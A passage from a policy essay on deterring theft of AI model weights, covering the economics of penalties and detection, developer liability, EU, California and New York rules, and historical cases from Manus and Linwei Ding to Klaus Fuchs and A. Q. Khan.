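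The comparison between recall and detection has a weakness, because the formula treats p and r as independent, yet many victims go to court to get their property back. If they know that they cannot, fewer will sue, so the loss of recall also lowers the chance of punishment. When p is low, even a small fall in it raises the necessary penalty a lot. If p drops from 25 to 20 per cent because some victims do not sue, the necessary penalty rises by another $500 million, which is more than the direct effect of losing recall.

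Governments can reduce this problem by giving someone a reason to punish. A developer who can win double damages may sue even if the weights cannot be recalled. Prosecutors may care about their reputation for following through, since they expect to deal with other thieves later. Stigler argued that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as instructions, and complained that agencies justify their budgets by listing activities. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, which reported inspecting 12,625 plants in a year to check the labels on furs and textiles. An agency that needs a long list of cases will be tempted to pursue sellers who kept good records instead of competent thieves.

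Once regulators announce that they will not enforce a rule, it no longer deters anyone, however large the penalty on paper. The US licence requirement for model weights was in this position from May 2025 until its repeal.

### Deterring the next act

A thief who has copied a model can keep the file to himself, use it in a business, sell it or post it publicly. Each of these is a new act with its own gain and its own chance of punishment, so a government that failed to deter the theft may still deter what follows.

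The later acts are often easier to deter. Suppose a company secretly runs a stolen model for its own staff, and could earn another $50 million by offering it to customers. The developer could test a public product, so assume an 80 per cent chance of punishment. An extra penalty of just over $62.5 million would then deter the sale even if the court recovered none of the money, compared with the $2 billion needed to deter the original theft.

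Repeated sales also help the authorities. If each sale carries a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a dealer who sells to ten buyers has a 65 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. This assumes that the sales are independent and that he does not become more careful.

Marginal deterrence is economists' term for discouraging a worse act by punishing it more heavily than a lesser one. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, if stealing a model already carries the maximum sentence, a thief whom the police have identified faces no further penalty for publishing it. The law should therefore reserve its heaviest penalties for publishing the model or selling it to dangerous buyers, and give a lower penalty to a thief who kept the file to himself.

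Polinsky and Shavell note that under such a scale, a government may have to set the penalty for simple theft so low that more people steal, in order to leave room for a harsher penalty for the worse act. They suggest that a government can also discourage the worse act by searching harder for those who commit it. For weights, this would mean assigning more investigators to a thief who has begun to sell or publish them.

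If a thief is still undetected, selling or publishing the model would draw attention to the original theft, so a heavy penalty for the theft gives him a strong reason to do neither. That reason disappears once the police identify him. Prosecutors then need something left to threaten or offer, such as a shorter sentence if no copy appears during the next few years.

The same reasoning applies to a buyer who has returned a drive under a court order but may have kept a copy. A large additional penalty if the copy is ever found gives the buyer a reason to delete it. The penalty works best against a company that will still exist and be able to pay several years later.

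### When there are many holders

Suppose each unauthorised holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing the file to someone else in a given year. With one holder, there is a 95 per cent chance that the file is not passed on that year. With twenty, the chance is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent.

As the number of holders grows, it makes sense to put less effort into watching individuals and more into measures that affect all of them, such as a credible penalty for anyone who resells. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of letting the weights spread. If the authorities made one holder completely safe, for example by watching him all year, they would raise the chance of containment from 95 to 100 per cent if he were the only holder, but only from about 36 to 38 per cent if there were nineteen others. A general threat that reduced every holder's risk to 1 per cent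 would raise the chance for all twenty to about 82 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the holders decide independently, but the same prosecution might frighten all of them, or the same buyer might approach them all. If they tend to make the same choice, the chance that nobody passes the file on is higher than 36 per cent. If all twenty always make the same choice, it is 95 per cent.

Assuming a constant 5 per cent is probably too optimistic, however. A company that believes it is the only holder has a commercial reason to keep the model secret, but that reason is much weaker when nineteen others have the same file and any of them could undercut its price or publish the model. It is therefore best to act while there are only a few holders, which is another reason for developers to report a theft quickly.

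### Making the developer liable

The developer is easy to find, has money, and can make theft harder by limiting access to the weights, monitoring the network and vetting its staff. Stigler observed that the law already leaves owners of large properties to do much of their own policing, and thought that a typical city surely has more watchmen than policemen.

A developer has good reason to guard its model, but theft can also harm other people. Suppose better security would cost $60 million a year and reduce the annual chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the improvement saves it an average of $25 million a year, which is less than the security costs. If criminals would also use the stolen model to do $1.5 billion of damage to other people, the improvement saves an average of $100 million a year in total. Making the developer liable for the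 damage to others would give it a reason to pay for the better security.

The government can impose this liability after a theft or penalise poor security before one. Polinsky and Shavell compare a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with one whose tank has burst. The penalty for the substandard tank can be smaller because it only has to match the harm expected on average. A smaller penalty is useful when the harm could exceed what the company owns, as it might if a very capable model were misused. But an inspector has to know what a safe tank looks like, whereas a spill is easy to see. The theft of weights may go unnoticed, which strengthens the case for inspecting security beforehand.

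There are serious objections to making the developer liable. The developer is a victim of the theft, and it may be unable to stop the most capable state attackers however much it spends. If it has to pay after every theft, the liability partly becomes a tax on developing models. Supporters of liability may welcome this, since a company that pays for all the harm it helps to cause will build fewer dangerous models. If the developer has to pay only when its security was inadequate, a court has to decide what would have been adequate against attack methods that change every few months. Polinsky and Shavell note that companies often take excessive precautions when they fear that a court will get this wrong.

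Liability would make theft less likely, but perhaps its worst effect would be to discourage developers from reporting the thefts that still happen. A developer may be the only one who knows about a theft, and has a reason to say nothing if admitting it brings a huge liability. The authorities would then lose the early weeks, when only one party may hold the stolen weights, and the thief would be harder to catch.

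### The duties now in force

EU law mainly regulates the precautions taken to prevent a leak. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and for the equipment they run on. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, adds that this protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and mentions securing the weights.

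The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs must state which attackers its security can withstand, including outside criminals and its own staff, and adopt the listed protections or equivalents. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these protections include background checks on people with access to the weights. The company must also notify the EU's AI Office within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that someone has taken the weights. Fireworks AI needed a month for its investigation, so early reports may contain little more than the suspicion.

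The code's duty to protect a model ends when its weights become publicly available. The code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. This is sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can get a better one free, but the exemption applies no matter who published the better model. On a literal reading, a thief who posts a leading model's weights frees every company from the duty to protect its weaker models. A developer can also end its duty to protect a model by publishing the weights itself.

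The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent would be €600 million. If the developer expected a 25 per cent chance of the full fine for poor security, it would have reason to spend up to €150 million to avoid it. The actual chance is probably much lower. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which studies how the Act copes with AI systems that act on their own, argues that the Act relies heavily on industry to regulate itself and that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise.

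California's law, SB 53, requires much less. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53* (2025), developers with annual revenues above $500 million that build the largest models must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and follow what they publish. The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer can comply by publishing weak protections and following them. Late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of serious security or the value of the weights.

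SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers that someone has copied its best model apparently has no duty under this provision to tell the state if nobody has been hurt yet. This is like waiting for the spill in Polinsky and Shavell's example, and by the time someone is hurt, many more parties may have the weights.

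New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting period to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Both state laws face some political risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

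Neither the EU's fines nor California's civil penalty compensates people harmed by a stolen model. Victims would have to sue the developer for negligence, and US courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. A legislature could change this by making the developer liable for inadequate security but sharply reducing the amount owed if the developer reported the theft within days. The developer would then have a reason to guard the weights and, if that failed, to report the theft while the authorities might still find the first holder.

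## Case reports: unwinding, deletion, prosecution and damages

Deterrence depends on what authorities do once they find someone who has illicitly acquired a model. The closest real case to an unlawful sale of an AI developer is Meta's purchase of Manus. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase in 2026, four months after the deal closed.

### Meta and Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as browsing the web and writing reports. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the start-up behind it began in China in 2022, then moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta paid about $2 billion for the company and took over on 29 December 2025. Because Manus ran mainly on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, Meta was buying software, engineers and customers more than weights.

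China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it. The law firm O'Melveny notes in *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) that the decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It was the first time China had ordered the reversal of a completed deal under its 2021 rules on foreign investment. Chinese officials had also considered export controls and data-transfer rules, but neither would have let them reverse a change of ownership.

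By then there was a lot to reverse. Quartz reported that Meta had paid, Manus's staff had joined Meta, and Tencent and other early investors had cashed out their shares.

Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, relays Bloomberg's report of a firewall separating the two companies. From the start of June, Manus's staff could no longer access Meta's internal data systems, and Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. A memo told Meta's staff to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems.

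The firewall went up five months after the purchase and about five weeks after the order, which left plenty of time for copying. Moving the projects may have been harmless, since many were probably just employees' half-finished work. But it means some of what Meta had made with Manus stayed at Meta.

In August Manus announced that it would delete some users' data. According to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), the deletion covered data generated since 29 December and took place between 23 and 24 August. Users could back up their data beforehand and restore it on the 25th. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them. Since users could restore their data, the aim was presumably to remove it from systems connected with Meta. The announcement did not cover Manus's source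 code or anything Meta's engineers had built from it.

Manus was independent again under its original founders by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It is less clear whether Meta got its money back. In June the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a $2 billion plan involving some investors who had just cashed out, under which Manus might become a joint venture incorporated in China. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) still called the ownership unresolved.

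Beijing managed all this even though a Chinese court could not easily have compelled either the Californian buyer or the Singaporean company. It had leverage over two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, whom it called to meetings in Beijing in March and then barred from leaving the country, as Reuters reported and Quartz relayed. Meta probably also considered its own business, since advertisers based in China accounted for about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024. An exit ban is a crude tool that can trap people whom no court has convicted. It also works only on people who are in the country, so a thief who has planned ahead will avoid it by staying away.

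No outsider can tell whether Meta kept a copy of Manus's code. No government or company has published an inspection report or a sworn certificate of deletion, and the one-sentence order set no standard for what counted as unwinding. The commission may have received private assurances. China still seems to have got much of what it wanted, because the founders are running Manus again outside Meta, and O'Melveny expects the order to discourage other foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese origins. Losing the founders would matter much less to a buyer who only wanted the weights.

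### Model deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy their own models as well as data. The companies had built the models with information that the FTC said they had obtained or used unlawfully.

| Company | Date | What it had to destroy | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | December 2019 | Data on Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it | None |
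| Everalbum | May 2021 | Face-recognition models trained on customers' photos | None |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | March 2022 | Models built with data taken from children under 13 without parental consent | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid | December 2023 | Images of shoppers and any models derived from them | None |

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. The FTC's order gave it 90 days to destroy the models and then required a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The company, by then called Paravision, replied that it had already released a newer model trained without any Ever photos. It therefore lost an old model but kept its product, its customers and whatever its engineers had learned.

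The other orders worked much the same way. The FTC can demand records, question employees and ask a court for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but it starts from the company's own statement. It has not published an inspection of the servers in any of the four cases, and even an inspection could have missed a hidden copy.

The Cambridge Analytica case gives good reason to doubt such statements. The political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. When Facebook found out in 2015, it asked the company to delete the data and accepted written assurances that it had. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that copies still existed and that its reporters had seen some of the raw data. By the time the FTC issued its own order the following year, the company was bankrupt and had stopped operating, leaving hardly anyone to carry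 out the order.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff had wrongly accused customers. Because outside vendors had supplied the technology, the order also required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them, and to ask for written confirmation. The FTC therefore relied on Rite Aid to report what the third parties had told it. Rite Aid was not ideal for this role because, according to the FTC, it had already broken a 2010 order on data security. The company closed its last stores in 2025, well before its five-year ban on face recognition would have ended.

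These cases were well suited to deletion orders. The FTC knew who held each model, and the companies were American or did business in the United States. Most of them also wanted to keep trading, so their managers had reason to fear a perjury charge. That risk was probably not worth taking to keep a hidden copy of an old face-recognition model, but it might be for a frontier model.

### When destroying a model is proportionate

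Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in 2021 that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it builds with them. Deleting the data alone would leave the company with most of the benefit. The law professor Tiffany Li calls the lasting imprint of data on a model trained on them an "algorithmic shadow". But she warns that destroying models could hurt small start-ups more than large companies and discourage new companies from entering the market.

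Daniel Wilf-Townsend, another law professor, makes the most developed case for restraint in *The Deletion Remedy*. He points out that deletion orders apply to any model whose training included unlawful data, however little that data contributed. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a model, and 1 per cent of its training text came from a publisher who would have licensed it for $2 million. Destroying the model would cost the company a hundred times the price of the licence. Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts weigh how culpable the company was, how much hardship each side would suffer and whether a narrower order would do. Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model without destroying it, would be the obvious narrower remedy if it worked reliably.

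A remedy that never costs a company more than the licence gives it no reason to ask permission first. Destroying the whole model is partly a punishment, and it seems better to admit this and ask how large a punishment the company deserves. A fine would often be easier to set at the right level than deletion.

Proportionality is a weaker objection when a taker has copied someone else's weights, because the whole model is the victim's work. Even a taker who has spent $5 million fine-tuning the stolen model can keep his own training data and start again from an open-weight model. The objection is stronger in distillation cases, because the new model is partly the taker's work.

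### Linwei Ding

Google also relied on a signed promise of deletion, and soon regretted it. According to The Wire China's account of the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, the company's security staff noticed in December 2023 that he had uploaded 66 files from his work computer to a personal account. An investigator questioned Ding, who was in China, by video on 8 December. Ding denied that he had another job, but he had founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and was looking for investors. He signed a "self-deletion affidavit" affirming that he had deleted any confidential Google documents from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case.

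By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. He had pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into a notes app and converted them into PDFs, which removed the identifying details that Google's monitoring software looked for. He also downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the affidavit.

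The files described Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models, but they did not contain model weights. Google learned what Ding was doing only when someone outside the company told it about a presentation he gave in Beijing, which included a slide with an offer to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google cut off his access within about an hour. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

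This case comes about as close to a successful recall as any of these. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents, or even opened them after uploading them. They did allege that a video he shared with a Chinese investor showed technology built by Google. The files had been in his personal cloud account for well over a year, so the lack of evidence does not rule out another copy.

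A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, an element of the offence. He left the theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

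Each theft count still carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. They also cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the restitution as nearly $190,000 and the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding was appealing his conviction in October.

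The sentence was light even for this kind of crime. The US Department of Justice reported that another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine after pleading guilty to a single count. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, and the secrets concerned missile detection. Judges treat military secrets more seriously, and US sentencing guidelines also tie the recommended term for theft closely to the loss the thief caused or intended. A thief caught before using or selling anything has usually caused little loss. This gives someone who has copied a model a reason not to spread it, but a year in prison may do little to discourage the copying itself.

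On 19 October the government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to or connected with MiraclePlus, the Beijing investment firm that had backed Ding by taking a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law that lets it act against foreigners who benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets without taking them to court. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the department first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian company that trades as Operation Zero.

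Sanctions of this kind can reach companies that will never answer a US summons, but they may also reach the wrong companies. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. They said he invented a reference from a Google vice-president and downloaded a voice changer the day before a call on which he would have had to impersonate the vice-president. If MiraclePlus believed him, the sanctions serve mainly as a warning to investors to check where a founder's technology comes from. That could still help, because a thief who cannot raise money will struggle to pay for the chips he needs.

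### Sinovel

Unlike Ding, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel got as far as building a product, and its supplier, American Superconductor (AMSC), nearly collapsed. AMSC, a Massachusetts company, supplied the electronics and software that controlled Sinovel's wind turbines. In March 2011 Sinovel stopped accepting deliveries. It owed AMSC more than $100 million for goods it had already received, and had contracts to buy over $800 million more.

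Sinovel had recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an AMSC engineer in Austria, who sent it the source code it needed to run its turbines without AMSC. AMSC staff discovered this a few months later, when they examined a turbine in China and found it running a version of their software that they had never released. Sinovel also shipped turbines with copied code to Massachusetts, where investigators could collect the software as evidence. A thief of model weights would probably not put a copy within investigators' reach.

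An Austrian court sent Karabasevic to prison for a year in 2011. US prosecutors charged Sinovel in 2013, and a jury in Wisconsin convicted it in January 2018. That July, a judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and fined Sinovel $1.5 million. AMSC had also cut nearly 700 jobs, more than half its workforce.

Most of the money came from a settlement that the two companies reached just before the sentencing. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, with $32.5 million due at once and the rest within ten months, and AMSC received both payments. The settlement equaled about a tenth of the loss and a little over half of the unpaid bill. Prosecutors had also charged two Sinovel employees, who remained in China, beyond the prosecutors' reach.

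The settlement also gave Sinovel a licence to use some of the disputed technology in its turbines. By 2018 the software had been in Chinese wind farms for seven years and AMSC could not have removed it, so AMSC accepted payment for use it could not prevent. A developer may want a similar settlement if a foreign company has built the developer's weights into its products. The settlement would provide some compensation, but other companies may conclude that they can steal first and get a cheap licence later.

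### Motorola, Hytera and the measures of damages

A civil court can award far more than a criminal fine. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner can recover its actual loss plus the taker's unjust enrichment, meaning any gain from the secret not already counted in that loss. Alternatively, the court can award a reasonable royalty, the price a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed for a licence. To punish a wilful and malicious taker, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation, which can triple the total.

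Motorola Solutions won one of the largest such awards, against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. In 2008 Hytera hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought source code and thousands of confidential documents with them. Hytera used these to build digital radios that competed with Motorola's around the world. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017. In February 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the judge later reduced to $543.7 million.

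The reduced award included $135.8 million in compensation under the trade-secrets act, based on Hytera's gains, and $271.6 million in exemplary damages, the maximum the act allows. The remaining $136.3 million was for copyright infringement. Most of Hytera's sales were outside the United States, so Hytera argued that a US court could not award damages for them. In July 2024 a federal appeals court rejected that argument for the trade-secret damages. The act applies to conduct abroad if the taker did something in the United States to further the theft, and Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. Copyright law has no such provision, so the court sent that part of the award back for recalculation.

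This ruling could help a developer whose model ends up abroad. A foreign company that advertises a service built on stolen weights to American customers might owe its worldwide profits, but one that uses the model only for its own research in its home country probably would not.

Motorola has found it much harder to collect the award than to win it. Hytera's US subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy within months of the verdict, and Motorola recovered only about $15 million from them. The judge refused to ban Hytera's radios permanently and instead ordered it to pay a royalty on further sales, but Hytera missed a royalty payment due in July 2022. It paid $56 million into escrow in September 2023, days after the court held it in contempt. By mid-2024, seven years after filing suit, Motorola had collected less than a quarter of the award.

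Hytera responded faster to a threat to its sales than to a debt. It had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its newer radios did not use Motorola's secrets, and the Chicago court ordered it to drop that case. When Hytera did not, the Chicago court fined it $1 million a day in April 2024 and barred it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world. Hytera moved to withdraw the Chinese case, and the appeals court suspended the penalties about two weeks after they began. Hytera could ignore a debt for years because most of its property was in China, but it needed dealers in other countries, and those dealers did not want to defy an American court.

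In January 2025 Hytera also pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, under an agreement that allowed a fine of up to $60 million. It is still in business. Nobody can take back what its engineers learned from Motorola's code, and the company has had more than fifteen years to design new products with that knowledge.

Hytera had profits that a court could count, but a company that runs a stolen model only for its own staff may have no identifiable profits. The developer would then want to claim the development costs the company had avoided. US appeals courts have differed on such claims. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services*, a Chicago appeals court in 2020 upheld $140 million for avoided research costs under Wisconsin law, although Tata had used Epic's documents only to compare the two companies' products. In *Syntel v. TriZetto*, a New York appeals court in 2023 threw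 out $285 million for avoided costs under the federal act. It reasoned that TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and that an injunction already stopped Syntel from using them.

The difference between *Epic* and *Syntel* could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to an AI developer. If a model cost $500 million to develop, the approach in *Epic* might let the developer claim a large part of that sum from anyone who copied it. Under *Syntel*, the taker could answer that it has gained nothing further because a court has forbidden it to use the model. That answer makes sense when the developer can check that the use has stopped, but with weights it usually can't. A court that accepts an unverifiable promise instead of awarding damages therefore exposes the developer to considerable risk. It would be safer to award at least a royalty for the period in which the taker may have been using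 the model.

### The cases that never reach a court

All of these takers did something conspicuous. Ding advertised Google's technology from a stage in Beijing, Sinovel sent copied software to the victim's home state, and Hytera sold its radios in competition with Motorola's. A more careful thief would not appear in the reports. Ten public cases would imply about twenty thefts if half of all thefts become public, but about two hundred if only one in twenty does. The reports would look the same either way, so a government cannot use them to estimate how likely a thief is to face punishment.

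The sums in the reports are also a poor guide to what thieves usually pay. Motorola and AMSC could afford to litigate for seven years or more, which many companies could not. Other companies settle before filing suit, often on confidential terms.

Case reports also leave out thefts that were deterred. If prosecutions for stealing AI technology fell next year, the cause could be that the sentences had frightened people off or that thieves had become better at hiding. Court files would contain no trace of an engineer who read about the FBI breaking down Ding's door and decided not to copy anything, or of one who read about the one-year sentence, decided the theft was worth the risk, and was never caught.

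## Case histories: weapon designs and machine tools

Several leaks of military technology from the 1940s to the 1980s are now old enough that governments have opened their archives and people on the receiving side have begun to talk, so historians can sometimes find out what a court could not. A stolen bomb design, like a stolen model, could not be recalled, but its recipient still had years of work ahead, and other governments could interfere with that work.

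### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Germany for Britain in 1933, joined the British atomic project in 1941. He was a communist and soon began passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. From 1943 he worked on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In June 1945 he gave his courier, Harry Gold, a description and a sketch of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans first tested one. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also passed on detailed information about the hydrogen bomb.

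American codebreakers reading old Soviet cables identified Fuchs in 1949, around the time the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The bomb was a close copy of the American one. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and on 1 March a British court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum for his offence. He served nine years, then moved to East Germany and returned to nuclear physics.

Fuchs's prison sentence did not recover the information he had leaked, but his confession helped the FBI find other spies. He recognised Gold from photographs, and Gold led the FBI to a second spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb. Fuchs's arrest also led Britain, the United States and Canada to suspend talks on atomic matters, though *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, concludes that the basis of their cooperation survived.

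Most estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet programme are small. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an interview in which Georgy Flerov, the physicist who had urged Stalin to start the project, said that all the spies together saved one or two years at most. Frank Close, Fuchs's biographer, seems to give Fuchs more credit. The Spectator's review *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon* reports his judgement that the stolen information formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project. Both views can be right, because a team that copies a design closely may still save little time if something other than the design was delaying it.

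Soviet participants had their own reasons to slant their accounts. When former intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists were furious and published the secret record. They admitted that the spies had kept them off false trails, but said they still had to solve many problems themselves. Both sides' claims can be checked against the September 1951 test of a bomb the Soviet Union designed itself, which was considerably more powerful than the copy. That test came two years after the first, which fits the upper end of the estimates, although by then the designers had the experience of building the copy.

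Making plutonium held up the Soviet project. It required finding uranium, building a reactor and building a chemical plant to process the fuel. The reactor started up only in June 1948, so even with perfect drawings in 1945, the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb much before 1949. Britain faced a similar delay without needing to steal anything. It decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and employed several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but did not test one until October 1952.

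### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

The other route to a bomb uses uranium enriched in the rare isotope uranium-235. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. One machine achieves very little, so a bomb programme needs thousands, built to fine tolerances from special metals.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at a Dutch engineering laboratory that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. His employer later had him translate Urenco's centrifuge designs. Frits Veerman, a technician and photographer who worked with him, noticed that Khan kept asking for more information and had sensitive documents at home. Veerman warned his superiors, but they ignored him, and he eventually lost his job. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with the designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

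The Dutch security service already suspected Khan but did not stop him. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could follow his contacts. Prosecutors eventually charged him only over letters he had sent from Pakistan asking former colleagues for secret information. An Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not been properly served with the summons, and prosecutors did not prosecute him again.

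The list of suppliers may have been as useful to Pakistan as the drawings. Pakistan bought parts, metals and machine tools from European companies, often legally, because export controls covered centrifuges but not yet all their components. It was making weapons-grade uranium by the early 1980s and tested its bombs in 1998.

Khan and his partners then sold centrifuge technology to Iran from 1987, to North Korea in the 1990s and to Libya from 1997. Libya also received drawings for a bomb. American and British intelligence services had agents or informants inside the network by about 2000, but they chose to keep watching it before acting. In October 2003 they had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to the Italian port of Taranto on its way from Dubai to Libya. The ship was carrying containers of centrifuge parts made by a factory in Malaysia.

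Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003. The seizure was one reason, because it made further denial difficult, but Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March and badly wanted an end to sanctions. By then Libya had spent six years and a great deal of money on the project. It had ordered 10,000 centrifuges but assembled only small test groups, and it had enriched no uranium. Aircraft and a ship carried the equipment and the bomb drawings to the United States in early 2004.

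Inspectors missed one container on the *BBC China*, and the Libyans reported it when it reached Libya in March 2004. The disarmament worked despite the failed inspection because Libya wanted to honor its agreement. A holder of stolen weights who had something to gain from being believed might also report copies that inspectors had missed.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The president pardoned him at once, and he spent five years under house arrest, where foreign investigators could not question him. Libya's surrender had no effect on Iran, which still had its drawings. Iran first enriched uranium in 2006, 19 years after its first deal with the network. Other governments made poor use of that delay, and Iran went on to install thousands of centrifuges.

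### The Tinner files

Some of Khan's designs ended up as computer files, so this part of the case most closely resembles a theft of weights. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco had supplied the network for years. Urs had overseen production at the Malaysian factory while informing for the CIA. When Swiss investigators seized the family's papers and computers, they found plans for centrifuges and nuclear weapons.

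In November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered the files destroyed, and it announced this only the following May. It said the plans must not reach terrorists or another state. Many critics suspected that it also wanted to hide the family's work for the CIA. A parliamentary committee later found that destroying the whole collection was disproportionate, since prosecutors had lost much of their evidence.

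Copies survived even in Switzerland, where in late 2008 officials found another set of some of the papers in the prosecutors' own archive. Investigators had also found electronic bomb designs on the network's computers in other countries, and nobody knew how many people had copied them. The Tinners accepted a simplified trial in 2012 and served no more time, because their sentences were either suspended or no longer than the time they had already spent in custody.

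Switzerland therefore damaged a prosecution to contain the designs, without being able to verify that it had contained them. A court dealing with stolen weights should be able to avoid choosing between prosecution and containment, because the developer still has the original. Independent experts can compare the seized file with it and record the result, and the court could then keep one sealed copy or none. But the court should count the copies that the police, experts and lawyers make along the way.

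### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The best documented leak of equipment involved machines for making ship propellers. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to agree on goods that none of them would sell to communist countries. COCOM had no treaty and no penalties, so each member enforced the list itself. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) traces how the Soviet Union got around the list.

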